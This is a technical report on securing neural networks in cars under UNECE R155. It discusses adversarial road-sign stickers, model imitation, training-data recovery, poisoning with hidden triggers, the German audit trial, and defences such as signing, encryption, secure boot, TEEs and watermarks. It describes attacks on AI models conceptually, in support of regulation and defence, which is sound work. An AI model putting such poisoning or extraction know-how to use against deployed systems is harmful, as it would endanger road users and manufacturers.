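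R155 defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a manufacturer might object that a sticker is not a cyber threat. Row 32.1 weakens that objection, because one of its examples, using a magnet to mislead a sensor on the gearbox, also involves no computer code. The remaining difference is that the magnet makes the sensor give a false reading, whereas the camera records the altered sign accurately and the network misreads it. An authority could reasonably ignore that difference, because the car ends up with false information either way.

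The listed mitigations fit these attacks even less well than the threat descriptions do. For row 32.1, UNECE requires measures against unauthorised access, but someone who puts a sticker on a road sign never accesses the car. For row 16.3, on interference with sensors, it requires security controls for systems with remote access, which are equally irrelevant to the sticker.

The most useful advice in Annex 5 is to compare data from different sources, which appears in rows about hacked monitoring systems and falsified mileage. For example, a car could compare the speed limit its camera reads with the one on its map, and treat a 100 km/h sign in a residential street as suspect. BSI recommends using context in a similar way against attackers who project fake signs onto walls or show them on electronic billboards. A manufacturer that identified adversarial inputs as a risk could adopt this measure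 instead of the unsuitable ones listed.

R155 also requires a car to provide data for analysing attempted attacks. In a sticker attack, the useful evidence is the camera image, because an ordinary log of network connections and failed logins would contain nothing unusual.

### Imitation

To imitate a driving model f, someone records many inputs x and the model's outputs f(x), then trains a substitute g to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

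|g(x) − f(x)|²

The substitute may have a completely different structure, since it only has to respond as the original does. It matches the original best in situations like those in the recordings. Someone who recorded only motorway driving would probably get a poor imitation of how the car behaves at a junction.

Row 19.1 covers the extraction of proprietary software, but an imitator does not extract any. Other rows cover some ways of collecting the recordings. For example, row 28.2 covers a debug port that the developers left open, which an imitator could use to read the network's detailed outputs. No row naturally applies if the imitator adds a camera to the windscreen and records the movement of the steering wheel.

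Wallace Ruiz lists rate limiting, access control and detection as mitigations for model theft. Rate limiting is no use in a car, because in ordinary driving the model receives 864,000 images an hour from eight cameras that each record 30 a second. A carmaker can still restrict access to the model's detailed outputs, which would leave someone copying the model with only the car's movements to learn from.

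A manufacturer can treat imitation of its model as a relevant risk for the same reasons as copying. Either could cause the manufacturer commercial loss, and someone could use the resulting model to design adversarial signs.

### Recovering training data

A trained network can reveal information about its training images. In *model inversion*, an attacker starts with a meaningless image and repeatedly adjusts it to make the network more confident that the image shows, say, a particular person. The result may resemble part of the training set. In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a photograph and wants to know whether the developers trained the network on it. Networks are often more confident about examples from their training set, so unusually high confidence suggests that the photograph was among them.

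Wallace Ruiz explains both attacks in terms of the confidence scores the network reports. A car has no reason to show these scores to its driver, but someone who has extracted the model can read them. Protecting the weights therefore also helps protect the people in the training images.

Most people in a driving model's training footage are passers-by. Row 19.2 protects "the owner's privacy information", and row 31.1 concerns personal data that leaks when a car changes hands, so neither covers a cyclist whom a test car filmed. Row 7.2 is broader because its mitigation, M8, covers personal data without limiting it to the owner's. However, UNECE presumably had in mind someone opening a file rather than reconstructing a face from a model's weights.

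R155's definition of risk includes harm to individuals, so it covers harm to the cyclist. But R155 leaves privacy legislation unaffected, and a manufacturer would probably deal with the problem under that legislation. The danger is likely to be small for a network that only distinguishes cyclists from pedestrians, since remembering faces does little to help with that task. A network trained to recognise individual drivers would be a more promising target.

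### The first German audit

In the December 2022 summary of *AIMobilityAuditPrep*, its project with the car-parts maker ZF and the testing company TÜVIT, BSI wrote that standards and methods for the specific risks of AI in cars were "still missing". The partners' 2023 paper, *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues), stated that R155 and ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in cars, did not consider AI. It proposed 50 requirements or best practices to fill the gap.

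The researchers adapted many of the requirements from ISO 26262 and used its risk levels, which run from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D. An auditor can then choose requirements to suit the function, with stricter ones for automatic steering than for a display.

The trial used a traffic-sign assistant, chosen from ten possible functions that included collision avoidance and lane keeping. The assistant shows signs to the driver but doesn't control the car. It was less relevant to safety than lane keeping, but it was simpler and took fewer resources to build. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, was trained for the task on a public dataset of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Its accuracy on ordinary images was above 99%, according to von Twickel (2023), in *Towards Secure AI Systems*, a presentation on BSI's work.

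The team tried three of the 50 requirements and tested one of them in two ways:

| Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | 2,580 images with simulated heavy rain | 2,031 correct (78.72%) | Failed |
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | 2,580 images altered by PGD | 552 correct (21.40%) | Failed |
| Training, test and evaluation datasets are independent | Review of documents, code and data | Three separate datasets | Passed |
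| The model's decisions can be explained | Heat maps for 60 images of each kind of sign | Decisions depended mainly on the centre of the image | Passed |

The pass mark for accuracy was 90%, which the researchers chose as an example. Adding rainy or otherwise altered images to the training data is a common way to make a network more robust. The researchers didn't do this, so a production system might do considerably better. The PGD attack also had a large budget of 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, each could change by almost a third of the full range. The attack changed digital images directly, but the researchers considered attacks with physical objects the larger threat. The trial is good evidence that an auditor can turn a general requirement into a test that a network fails, but it provides little evidence about cars on the road.

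A poisoned network could pass both checks. If someone poisons a collection of images before the developers divide it into three datasets, all three may contain the trigger and still be independent of one another. Heat maps of ordinary signs would also look normal, because the poisoned network behaves normally until the trigger appears.

#### Secret, unaltered or reliable?

None of the three requirements in the trial concerns keeping the weights secret or protecting them from tampering. The paper prints only those three of the 50 requirements in full and refers readers to the project report for the rest, so it gives no count by subject. It lists the technical aspects the 50 address: performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation. The list includes neither confidentiality nor tampering, although a requirement on monitoring or documentation could help to detect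 altered weights. The researchers left privacy for future work.

The paper includes side-channel attacks among the worst cases in which a system must still perform well. *BarraCUDA* recovered weights through a side channel, the chip's electromagnetic field. An attack like that need not change the network's outputs, so a car could leak its entire model and still meet the requirement.

The 2021 ENISA and JRC report also focused mostly on attacks that make a car misbehave. It noted that the evidence so far came from theory and controlled experiments. It recommended checking the security of models and data throughout their life, not just once during development, and suggested compliance with R155 as a way to secure the AI supply chain.

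### What has changed since 2023

According to von Twickel, BSI's next project, AIMobilityAudit, was meant to apply the requirements to industrial systems, test existing defences, and produce a technical guideline for type approval. In January 2025, BSI submitted *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* to GRVA. GRVA's agenda, *Artificial Intelligence in vehicles*, lists the document for an exchange of views, so it is not binding.

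As its title indicates, the guideline offers a process for deriving requirements and evaluating them. This is sensible because a sign reader and a motion planner need different tests. Under this process, however, keeping the model secret becomes a requirement only if the people using it treat theft as a threat. BSI's public introduction to AI in cars describes poisoning and adversarial inputs as the new attacks and does not mention model theft. The agency therefore seems to care most that the model works reliably and that nobody has corrupted its training, and much less about keeping the model secret.

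ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers unsafe behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in a vehicle's AI, according to the scope published by BSI Group, the British standards body. An output insufficiency could be a network that misses cyclists at dusk. A hardware error could be a memory chip fault that changes a stored weight, so the specification does cover some accidental alteration. The scope does not list theft or deliberate tampering, so a manufacturer could meet the specification without protecting its model from being copied.

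#### Combining safety and security

Safety engineers and security engineers usually analyse the same network separately. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, April 2026) combines a TARA with the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262, which rates how severe an accident would be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could prevent harm. The paper applies this combined method to camera perception in cars that can drive themselves at least some of the time.

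Their analysis starts from five weaknesses of neural networks: poor performance in unfamiliar situations, heavy demand for computing power, decisions that nobody can explain, implausible outputs such as floating pedestrians, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. For each, they identify an accident it could cause and a way someone could exploit it. For example, a network may fail in an unfamiliar scene whether the scene arises by chance or someone creates it deliberately.

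The safety and security analyses sometimes give different results, which is a good reason to do both. In the paper, implausible outputs have a fairly low safety impact but a higher security risk, because an attacker can cause them on purpose.

| Threat | Feasibility | Risk | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated images in the training data | High | High | Monitor the integrity of the dataset |
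| A sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium | High | Physical robustness and adversarial training |
| A crafted object that adds noise to sensor data | Medium | High | Robust training and detection |
| An implausible object that causes a wrong decision | Low | Medium | Plausibility checks |
| Late outputs that affect planning | Low | Low | Accept and monitor |

The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgment. Poisoning may not be as easy as the table suggests. The paper cites "easy injection", but that depends on where the images come from. An attacker may easily add a picture to a public dataset but might need an accomplice on the staff to add one to a carmaker's private collection.

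Pavlitska and colleagues define six assets and analyse three: the integrity of sensor data, the network's behaviour, and its outputs. They set aside the software environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the update and training pipeline because the five weaknesses don't directly affect them. That is reasonable for a paper about weaknesses in networks, but it leaves out most of the places where someone would tamper with a stored model. None of the threat scenarios involves replacing the weights, and none of the security goals concerns confidentiality. The paper focuses on making the model reliable and protecting it from corrupted training, so a carmaker that used it as a complete TARA would miss the theft or replacement of the weights.

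A June 2026 presentation by Wallace Ruiz, who works for the testing company DEKRA, goes further. It describes model theft as a breach of the confidentiality of a model's parameters and includes the weights among the things to evaluate. It also covers reliability and tampering. But these are one expert's slides and do not bind manufacturers or authorities.

### Do general rules already cover these attacks?

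Carmakers can reasonably reply that R155 already covers neural networks without naming them, because it requires protection against risks whatever technology is involved. Abate makes a version of this argument for the carmakers' association OICA in *Current status on the interplay of AI, vehicle safety and responsible AI*. According to Abate, manufacturers test software before release whether or not machine learning produced it, later changes go through the software update management system, and type approval already addresses at least some of the risks of unauthorised access and manipulation.

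The UN's cybersecurity group acted on a similar view in 2023. Its British co-chair told GRVA that the group's terms of reference did not mention AI because it had not identified any AI-specific deliverables, according to the session report under UNECE's *Proposal for an update of Recommendations for Automotive Cyber Security* (2023).

General rules are valuable because the duty to consider other relevant risks can cover attacks that were unknown when the rules were written. A list of attacks on neural networks from 2020 would have become outdated quickly, and a manufacturer might have treated it as complete.

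But Annex 5 is much less technology-neutral than this argument implies. It mentions SQL attacks on databases, floods of messages on a CAN bus, JTAG ports, and a magnet held against one particular kind of sensor. A row that gave poisoned training data as an example would fit among these.

Verification is the harder problem. Under R155, the authority or technical service checks documents and tests a sample of the manufacturer's security measures on a vehicle, focusing on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. If the manufacturer never listed adversarial inputs, or rated them as negligible, the tests may well leave them out. An assessor who knows the field can object, but R155 requires only cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment (it gives ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples), not knowledge of machine learning. ENISA and the JRC identified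 a lack of expertise in AI security as a major barrier within the industry itself.

The checks a competent assessor could make depend on the attack. For poisoning, the assessor can check where the images came from, who could change them, and whether the stored dataset still matches its recorded hash. Driving the finished car is unlikely to help, because the assessor doesn't know which trigger to look for. Records that show no tampering are useful evidence, but they cannot show that the supplier's images were free of poisoning when they arrived.

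Adversarial inputs are much easier to test, as the German trial showed, but the result depends on numbers that R155 does not contain. Wallace Ruiz's template requires that a given adversarial pattern, within a given limit on the change, not push the error above a given level, but someone has to fill in all three values. With a pass mark of 20% instead of 90%, the German network would have passed the PGD test. Two authorities could therefore follow R155, test the same car, and reach opposite verdicts.

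An assessor could test for imitation by giving a team a car and a month to train a substitute, but no rule specifies how closely the substitute would have to match the original to count as a successful theft. The most practical check for the recovery of training data may be a simple review of documents, for example to see whether the developers blurred faces before training. This doesn't measure how much training data the network retains, but blurring reduces what anyone could recover.

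According to Wallace Ruiz, evaluators still lacked a catalogue of attack methods for AI in June 2026. Without one, "any other relevant risk" covers only the risks that the manufacturer and the assessor happen to know about.

Rarity is a poor reason to give attacks on neural networks a low feasibility rating under ISO/SAE 21434, because the rating concerns how hard an attack is, not how often it has happened. From February 2024 to March 2025, BSI reviewed 107 reports of security flaws or incidents involving the car industry, according to heise online's *BSI* (2025). Of the 59 it classified, 46 came from security analyses or research, and criminal exploitation was still rather rare. But BSI named manipulative inputs to AI components as a risk in the same report. A manufacturer that waits for criminal use before acting may already have installed a poisoned model across its fleet.

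The UN now has a separate group on AI in vehicles. Its draft document describes how the industry uses AI, the benefits and risks, and emerging practices for managing the risks (UNECE, *AI informal group status report to GRVA*, 2026). Binding rules are not close. In January 2026, Canada's representative urged experts to work with industry and not to consider regulation mature enough (session report under UNECE, *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*, 2026). A new row in Annex 5 would more naturally come from the cybersecurity group, which maintains R155. Under its draft terms of reference from June 2026, that group is to keep considering whether the regulation needs changes (UNECE, *CS/OTA*, 2026).

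## How can a manufacturer protect the model inside the car?

A manufacturer can make it very hard to run an altered driving model in its cars, because the car can reject weights that fail a check. But the manufacturer can only make copying the model slow and expensive, because the car has to decrypt the weights in order to drive, and it does so on a computer that belongs to the owner.

A manufacturer needs separate defences for each stage of a model's delivery and use. After a carmaker retrains its perception network to detect cyclists at dusk, for example, the new weights travel from the company's servers to the car's storage, then into memory, and finally into the processor that runs the network.

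### Signing and encrypting the file

Before the file leaves the company, engineers calculate a hash of the weights W and sign it with a private key:

s = Sign(private key, H(W))

The car stores the matching public key. It hashes the file it receives and uses the public key to check that the signature s is valid for that hash. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the check fails. An attacker can't produce a new signature, because the private key never leaves the company.

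A signature doesn't hide the weights, and a thief's own computer doesn't have to check it. To keep the weights secret, the engineers also have to encrypt them:

C = Encrypt(k, W)

The encrypted file C is useless without the key k, even to someone who removes the storage chip and reads it directly. But encryption doesn't replace a signature. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a chip design that encrypts the weights quickly by combining each bit with a bit from a secret stream. If someone flips a bit in the encrypted file, the same bit flips in the decrypted weights, and the chip doesn't detect the change. Naskar calls this a "security-critical gap" and warns that a few flipped bits could make a network misclassify a chosen target. A manufacturer that wants both secrecy and integrity therefore has to encrypt the file and sign it.

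### One key for the fleet, or one for each car?

The car needs the key k to decrypt its model's weights. The simplest arrangement is to store the same key in every car, but then a thief who extracts it from one car can decrypt the weights from any of them.

Keys unique to each car limit the damage. A separately encrypted file for every car would be cumbersome, since an 8 GB model for a million cars comes to eight million gigabytes. Naskar's design instead encrypts the weights once, with a model key, and then encrypts only that key for each car:

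B = Encrypt(car's public key, model key and hash of the approved program's certificate)

With the 2,048-bit keys Naskar describes, B is 256 bytes long, so a million cars need only 256 MB in total. Only a chip with the matching private key can open B, and the chip makes the model key available only when the approved program requests it.

| Arrangement | If a thief extracts the decryption key from one car | When the manufacturer sends the next version |
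|---|---|---|
| Same key in every car | The key opens every car's file | The old key still works, unless the manufacturer can replace it in every car |
| One model key, encrypted separately for each car | The model key opens this version of the file from any car | A new model key makes the stolen one useless |
| Separate file and key for each car | The key opens only that car's file | The thief can read new files for that car until the manufacturer stops sending them |

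If every car runs the same weights, a thief can get the model under any of the three arrangements by breaking into just one car. Giving each car its own keys mainly stops one leak from making every later leak easy. It also lets the manufacturer stop sending new versions of the model to a car it knows is compromised, though the thief can buy another.

A shared secret is more dangerous if cars also use it to check whether files are genuine, because a thief who extracts it from one car can then forge a model that every other car will accept. Public-key signatures avoid this, because the car holds only the public key.

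The private keys belong in a hardware security module (HSM) or a similar protected part of the chip. Nvidia's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning* describes how keys are installed in an older generation of its DRIVE car computers. A secure facility prepares an encrypted package of keys, and the factory burns its contents into each chip's fuses, which are tiny circuits that can be set only once. According to Nvidia's *Security Keys List*, its Jetson Orin and Thor computers use a key in the fuses to derive the keys that protect other stored keys.

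Even if a hardware security module (HSM) keeps the decryption key secret, an attacker who takes control of the program approved to use the key can have the HSM decrypt the weights as usual and then read them.

### Starting the computer

The signature on the weights is useful only if the software that checks it is genuine. Secure boot deals with this by starting from unchangeable code built into the chip. That code checks the signature on the next program before running it, that program does the same for the one after it, and so on.

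According to Nvidia's *DRIVE AGX Boot Flow*, a security processor and a power-management processor start before the main CPU on DRIVE computers. The start-up software then checks the firmware, the operating system's kernel, and the hypervisor, which runs several operating systems separately on the same computer. Some firmware needs valid signatures from both the carmaker and Nvidia. Nvidia's *Authentication and Validation of Binaries*, which lists these checks, describes decryption as optional.

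That list does not mention a driving model's weights, so the carmaker has to extend the chain of checks to them. Nvidia's *Linux Security Hardening* describes one way to do this, a Linux feature called dm-verity. It divides a read-only file system into blocks and hashes each one, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until a single root hash remains. Secure boot protects the root hash. With blocks of 4 KB and hashes of 32 bytes, three levels of hashes are enough for an 8 GB model:

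128³ × 4,096 bytes ≈ 8.6 GB

With dm-verity, the kernel checks each block of the weights against a tree of hashes when the computer reads it, and the read fails if they don't match. This defeats an attacker who removes the storage chip, rewrites the weights and puts the chip back. dm-verity works only on read-only file systems, so a carmaker that stores downloaded models in a writable area needs a separate signature check.

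#### Old versions and old keys

Nvidia (2025) lists a feature of DriveOS, its operating software for cars, that checks the file system against a version counter, called a "ratchet", to block old versions. The counter also needs protection, because an attacker could otherwise copy the storage before an update and later restore both the old model and the old counter. Some storage chips have a special area that resists this, but according to Nvidia's *Security Framework*, DriveOS 7.0 supports it only on a separate type of flash chip, not on the two main types of storage. A carmaker that keeps its own version counter should therefore check which chip stores it.

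Signing keys can also become unsafe during a car's lifetime. According to Nvidia's *Secure Boot*, the Jetson Thor accepts 16 signing keys and can permanently reject 15 of them, so a manufacturer can retire a stolen key without replacing the computer. DriveOS 7 can check start-up software using signatures designed to resist quantum computers. This matters more for a car than for a phone because a car may be on the road for fifteen years.

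#### Debug ports

Before selling the car, the manufacturer can permanently disable its debug ports, or require a cryptographic login to use them so its technicians can still investigate faults later. Production builds of DriveOS also leave out debugging tools and disable command-line access over the network or a serial cable.

Locking these ports blocks the cheapest attacks, which need only a laptop and a cable. It does not stop someone from removing the storage chip or attacking the processor.

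### How much longer does the car take to start?

If the computer reads, decrypts and hashes the model one step at a time, the total time is:

T = S/r + S/d + S/h

Here S is the size of the model, and r, d and h are the speeds of reading, decryption and hashing. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides r and d for an 8 GB language model on a small board with a Rockchip 3588 processor. The board read from storage at 2 GB per second and decrypted all 8 GB in 0.9 seconds, or about 8.9 GB per second. The example below assumes a hashing speed of 2 GB per second and adds an invented 500 MB driving model for comparison.

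| Step | 500 MB model | 8 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Read from storage | 0.25 s | 4.0 s |
| Decrypt | 0.06 s | 0.9 s |
| Hash | 0.25 s | 4.0 s |
| Total | 0.56 s | 8.9 s |

Decryption and hashing add about 0.3 seconds for the smaller model and 4.9 seconds for the larger one. Checking the signature on the finished hash takes negligible time. If the computer can read, decrypt and hash different parts of the file at the same time, the total falls towards the time of the slowest step, 0.25 or 4 seconds, and the security measures add almost no start-up time. But a whole-file check gives its result only at the end, so the network must not steer the car before then. Block-by-block checking with dm-verity avoids this wait.

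Wang and colleagues also found that decryption accounted for little of the delay. A simple design for loading the 8 GB model into protected memory added 11.6 seconds. Finding enough protected memory took up to 4.2 of those seconds, and preparing the software took 2.3. Leaving the weights unencrypted would therefore save a carmaker little start-up time.

The manufacturer could instead put the computer to sleep when the driver parks, leaving the model in memory. DriveOS supports this kind of sleep. The car wakes quickly, but the weights may be readable in memory all night, which makes protecting the memory more important.

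### While the network is running

Encrypting the weights in storage does not protect them once the computer has decrypted them into memory. Naskar showed that weights can be copied from memory on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia board whose main processor and AI accelerator share the same memory. A program with administrator rights recovered every byte of the weights of three networks without exploiting any software flaw.

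Nvidia's *Disk Encryption* likewise warns that encryption cannot help if an attacker takes over a running program that has access to the disk. Drivers are also unlikely to want to type a password before every journey. Nvidia's *Linux-based Disk Encryption* explains that, in an older DRIVE generation, the system stores a passphrase and uses it each time it starts. The disk therefore unlocks for anyone, including a thief, who can start the computer normally.

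#### Isolating the process

The first defence for weights in memory is to keep other programs away from them. Nvidia recommends running each program under its own user account, with access only to the files it needs. AppArmor, a Linux security feature, can enforce such limits even if the program's own settings are too permissive. DriveOS also restricts programs' direct access to memory, which makes a demonstration like Naskar's harder to repeat. These measures stop an attacker who has broken into another program, such as the music player, from opening the weights file. They offer little protection if the attacker controls the kernel, because the kernel enforces them.

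A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect the weights even then. Arm's TrustZone, a common example, divides a processor into a normal side, which runs the main operating system, and a secure side, which runs a much smaller one. The hardware prevents the normal side from reading the secure side's memory. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) encrypt a model and put the key in the device's fuses, so that only a program on the secure side can decrypt and run the model.

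Their system runs the model on the CPU, but driving models usually need a GPU or another accelerator, which is harder to protect. *TEE-X* (2026), a system for large vision models, also runs its protected layers on the CPU, because using the GPU could expose the weights. Running a model on the CPU can be very slow. Wang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter language model took 164 seconds to process a prompt on the CPU, and that using an accelerator made this step 12.5 times faster.

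The secure side therefore borrows the accelerator. Handing it over in the ordinary way took 32 milliseconds, almost all of the 33 milliseconds a car has for each image if its cameras record 30 a second. The design leaves scheduling and power management on the normal side and puts only a small device driver, about 1,000 lines long, on the secure side. The full driver has about 60,000 lines, any of which could contain a flaw.

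Another approach is to disguise the weights and let an ordinary GPU calculate with them. Researchers have tried dividing networks between protected and ordinary hardware since at least 2020, according to the reference list of the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026). *Amulet* (2025) disguises the weights, and its protected networks take 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as unprotected ones on a GPU. A driving network that normally takes 20 milliseconds per image would take 56 to 96, too slow for 30 images a second. Wang and colleagues also warn that attackers who have a similar public network can break several schemes of this kind.

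*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving System* (2025) concludes that running the whole chain from perception to planning inside a TEE may cause the chain to miss its real-time deadlines, and suggests protecting only the most sensitive parts. A carmaker might protect the layers that took the most effort to train, but it would have to show that the exposed layers would not help a thief rebuild the protected ones.

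#### Encrypting the memory

A TEE does not necessarily encrypt its memory, so someone with the right equipment may be able to read the weights from the memory chips or the wires connecting them to the processor. Memory encryption prevents this by encrypting data as it leaves the processor and decrypting it as it returns. According to Nvidia's *Memory Encryption*, the feature is on by default on Jetson Orin and Thor boards and should have little or no effect on memory performance.

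Memory encryption protects the weights from someone with a hardware probe, but not from someone who has taken over the operating system, because the weights are decrypted automatically for any program with permission to read them.

The method on these boards also does not detect alteration. Adding integrity checks can slow the network because the processor has to fetch and verify extra data. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) compares four existing schemes on one accelerator design and finds slowdowns from 4.28% to 22.04%. A scheme runs faster when it checks 512 bytes at a time than when it checks 64. The paper proposes checking a whole layer of the network at once and keeping the check values on the chip, which adds almost no memory traffic.

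Naskar's design would keep the weights encrypted in shared memory and decrypt them only inside the accelerator, so that even the operating system could not read them. On a Jetson AGX Orin, fetching data from memory took 38.7 nanoseconds and preparing the secret stream to decrypt it took 12.1, so a chip could prepare the stream while waiting for the data. Naskar estimates that the extra circuit would occupy about 0.04 square millimetres and use 90 milliwatts, but nobody has built it yet.

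| Approach | Hardware | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model in a TEE (Vandenberghe) | Arm TrustZone, CPU only | Computer-vision models | 22% overhead over a version adapted by hand; 6% extra latency |
| TEE with a shared accelerator (Wang) | Rockchip 3588 | Language models, including Llama-3-8B | 5.2–28.3% longer before the first word; 1.3–4.9% slower afterwards |
| Disguised weights (*Amulet*) | GPU with a TEE | Several networks, including image networks | 2.8–4.8 times the unprotected cost |
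| Memory encryption with integrity checks | AI accelerator | Several neural networks | 4.28–22.04% slower |
| Decryption inside the accelerator (Naskar) | Proposed chip, using timings from existing ones | Small vision and language models | 1.6% less memory bandwidth (projected) |

The figures for the shared accelerator are the most encouraging for driving because a car loads its model once and then runs it for hours, so the higher start-up overhead matters less than the 1.3–4.9% overhead afterwards. However, a driving model has a deadline for each camera image, unlike a language model on a small board, so a carmaker would need to measure the worst delay as well as the average.

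#### Checking the weights while driving

A signature check at start-up cannot detect later changes to the weights in memory. To detect these, the car can hash the weights again at intervals and compare the result with the signed hash. For the 500 MB model, checking once a minute means hashing about 8.3 MB per second, or 0.4% of the hashing speed assumed above. The car could check often without slowing the network much.

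A separate protected processor should make the comparison, because an attacker who controls the main operating system could make software running on it report a match. The check can also miss a change that lasts only a few seconds. For accidental errors, DriveOS supports error-correcting memory, which can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. This helps with faulty memory chips but is not designed to stop an attacker.

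The manufacturer also has to decide what the car should do if a check fails while it is travelling at 120 km/h. Shutting down the network at once could be more dangerous than the altered weight. The car could load a clean copy while the driver takes over or, if it has no driver, switch to a simpler backup system and stop somewhere safe.

None of these defences stops adversarial inputs or imitation, which leave the stored weights untouched.

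### What hardware attacks reveal

All these defences work only if someone with physical access to a chip cannot extract the data it protects. Published attacks on driving computers and similar hardware show that this is sometimes possible. Researchers have obtained the key to Tesla's encrypted Autopilot weights, exploited a flaw in the Tegra X2's start-up code that no update can repair, and recovered weights from the electromagnetic field around Jetson chips. Encrypting the storage or memory would not stop the electromagnetic attack.

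Research on protected execution mostly leaves out these attacks. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory and leaks through side channels such as the electromagnetic field. Naskar covers physical access to the memory but excludes side channels and attempts to disturb the processor. Their low overheads are therefore for protection against a compromised operating system, and only partly for protection against an owner with laboratory equipment.

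The defences are still useful despite these results, because an attack that takes specialists several months will deter most people. But the manufacturer should assume that somebody will eventually break into one car, and make sure that nobody can use the secrets inside it to unlock or alter the rest of the fleet. It should keep its signing key out of the cars and encrypt each new version of the model with a new key.

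### A feature in the chip may not be switched on in the car

Nvidia's manuals show that a carmaker can buy a computer with most of these defences available, but not whether any particular carmaker uses them. Nvidia expects each carmaker to identify its own software assets, including data stores, and decide how to protect them. Those assets would include a driving model's weights. If the carmaker doesn't identify them, Nvidia's protections for its own files won't necessarily cover them.

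| Defence | What Nvidia provides | What the carmaker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Signature checks built into the chip | Make sure that the factory enables it |
| dm-verity | Support in DriveOS, with a setting to turn it on or off | Turn it on and store the weights in the protected file system |
| Disk encryption | A sample setup "for reference purposes only" | Design and configure its own |
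| AppArmor | Ready-made limits for Nvidia's own programs | Define limits for its own programs, which otherwise run unconfined |
| Memory encryption | On by default on Jetson Orin and Thor boards | Confirm that its own driving computer uses it |

Of these protections, secure boot is the hardest to fix if the manufacturer gets it wrong. According to Nvidia's *Understanding Security*, which covers an older DRIVE generation, the manufacturer has to enable it during production, and nobody can do so later through an update or in a garage. If the factory skips that step, the car may go on sale with a secure chip that accepts unsigned software.

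Nvidia supplies a development key for signing programs that run on the secure side of its Jetson computers, and instructs customers in its manual to change the key for production devices. If a product still used the development key, its own programs would pass the signature checks, but an attacker's program signed with the same key might pass too.

Nvidia's own documents seem to conflict on whether DriveOS protects against "Branch History Buffer" attacks, which let an untrusted program learn the contents of memory it shouldn't be able to read. The 2025 feature list for DriveOS includes this protection, but according to the hardening guide, Nvidia turns off the Linux kernel's protection against these attacks because tests showed a significant loss of performance. The documents may refer to different versions or different protections.

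The carmaker's actual settings or a test on a production car would be stronger evidence. The approval authority can see the settings and require a test, but the public usually sees neither.

### Proving theft afterwards

If the other defences fail, a watermark may help the manufacturer prove that a rival is using its model. Engineers choose some unusual images and train the network to give each one a particular wrong answer. If a suspect network gives the same wrong answers, it is probably a copy.

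Suppose there are 20 such images, and an unrelated network has a 5% chance of giving the chosen answer to each one. If the answers are independent, the chance that it matches at least ten is:

P = Σ C(20, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95²⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 10 to 20

This comes to about one in 90 million. The manufacturer should give the images and answers to a trusted third party before releasing the model. Otherwise the rival could argue that the manufacturer had searched for images on which the two networks happened to agree.

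The evidence can still be hard to get, because a rival's car may reveal only how it steers and brakes. The manufacturer might need a court order to see the network's outputs. A thief can also retrain the model, which may weaken the watermark. Rounding the weights for the car's chip might also weaken it, so engineers should test for the watermark in the final file.

Like a poisoned training image, this kind of watermark uses a secret pattern to make the network give a wrong answer. Teaching a driving model to misread a real stop sign would be reckless, so the engineers should use images that are very unlikely to appear on a road, such as blocks of coloured noise. They should also check that the training has not affected ordinary driving.

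A manufacturer could put a different watermark in each car's weights to identify which car a stolen copy came from. But each car's weights would then have a different hash, and R156 requires the manufacturer to keep integrity data for each software version. One watermark per production batch would be more practical, though it would identify only the batch.

### Matching the defences to R155

R155 names few technologies, so most of the matches below are inferences from UNECE's wording. M7 concerns access control, M9 unauthorised access, M11 key storage, M16 updates, and M22 external interfaces such as USB and diagnostic ports.

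| Defence | Mitigation in R155 | What it stops | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model file | M16 for updates, M7 for stored files | Running altered weights | Copying |
| Encrypted model file | M7 | Reading the weights from storage or an intercepted update | Weights in memory |
| Separate keys for each car, in an HSM | M11 | Using one car's key to unlock the whole fleet's later versions | The model in the car that someone breaks into |
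| Secure boot and dm-verity | M7 and M9 | Starting with altered software or weights | Flaws in the chip, and changes after start-up |
| Version ratchet | M16 | Reinstalling an old, genuine model | Flaws in the current model |
| Locked debug ports | M22 if reachable from outside; M23 (good development practice) for ports left over from development | Reading memory with a cable | Attacks on the chips themselves |
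| Process isolation or a TEE | M7 and M9 | Theft by other programs and, with a TEE, by the main operating system | Side channels and some physical attacks |
| Memory encryption | M7 | Reading the memory chips or their wiring | Programs with permission to read the weights |
| Integrity checks while driving | M9 | Lasting changes to the weights in memory | Brief changes, and copying |
| Watermark | None | Nothing, but it can help prove theft | The weights themselves |

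## What proof do manufacturers and suppliers give, and who checks it?

An approval authority can check whether a carmaker has switched on any of these defences, but it relies mostly on the carmaker's own documents. It tests only a sample of the protections, and the carmaker's risk ratings largely determine which ones. Outsiders see almost none of the evidence. If a supplier trained the driving model, even the carmaker may not know exactly how the supplier protects the weights.

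### What the assessor reads

UNECE's R155 divides the evidence for a vehicle approval into two parts. The manufacturer sends the first part to the authority or its technical service. This part describes the systems that matter for cybersecurity, the outcome of the risk assessment, the protections, the test results, and how the manufacturer considered its supply chain. The second part is any additional material, which the manufacturer can keep but must let the assessor inspect during the approval process.

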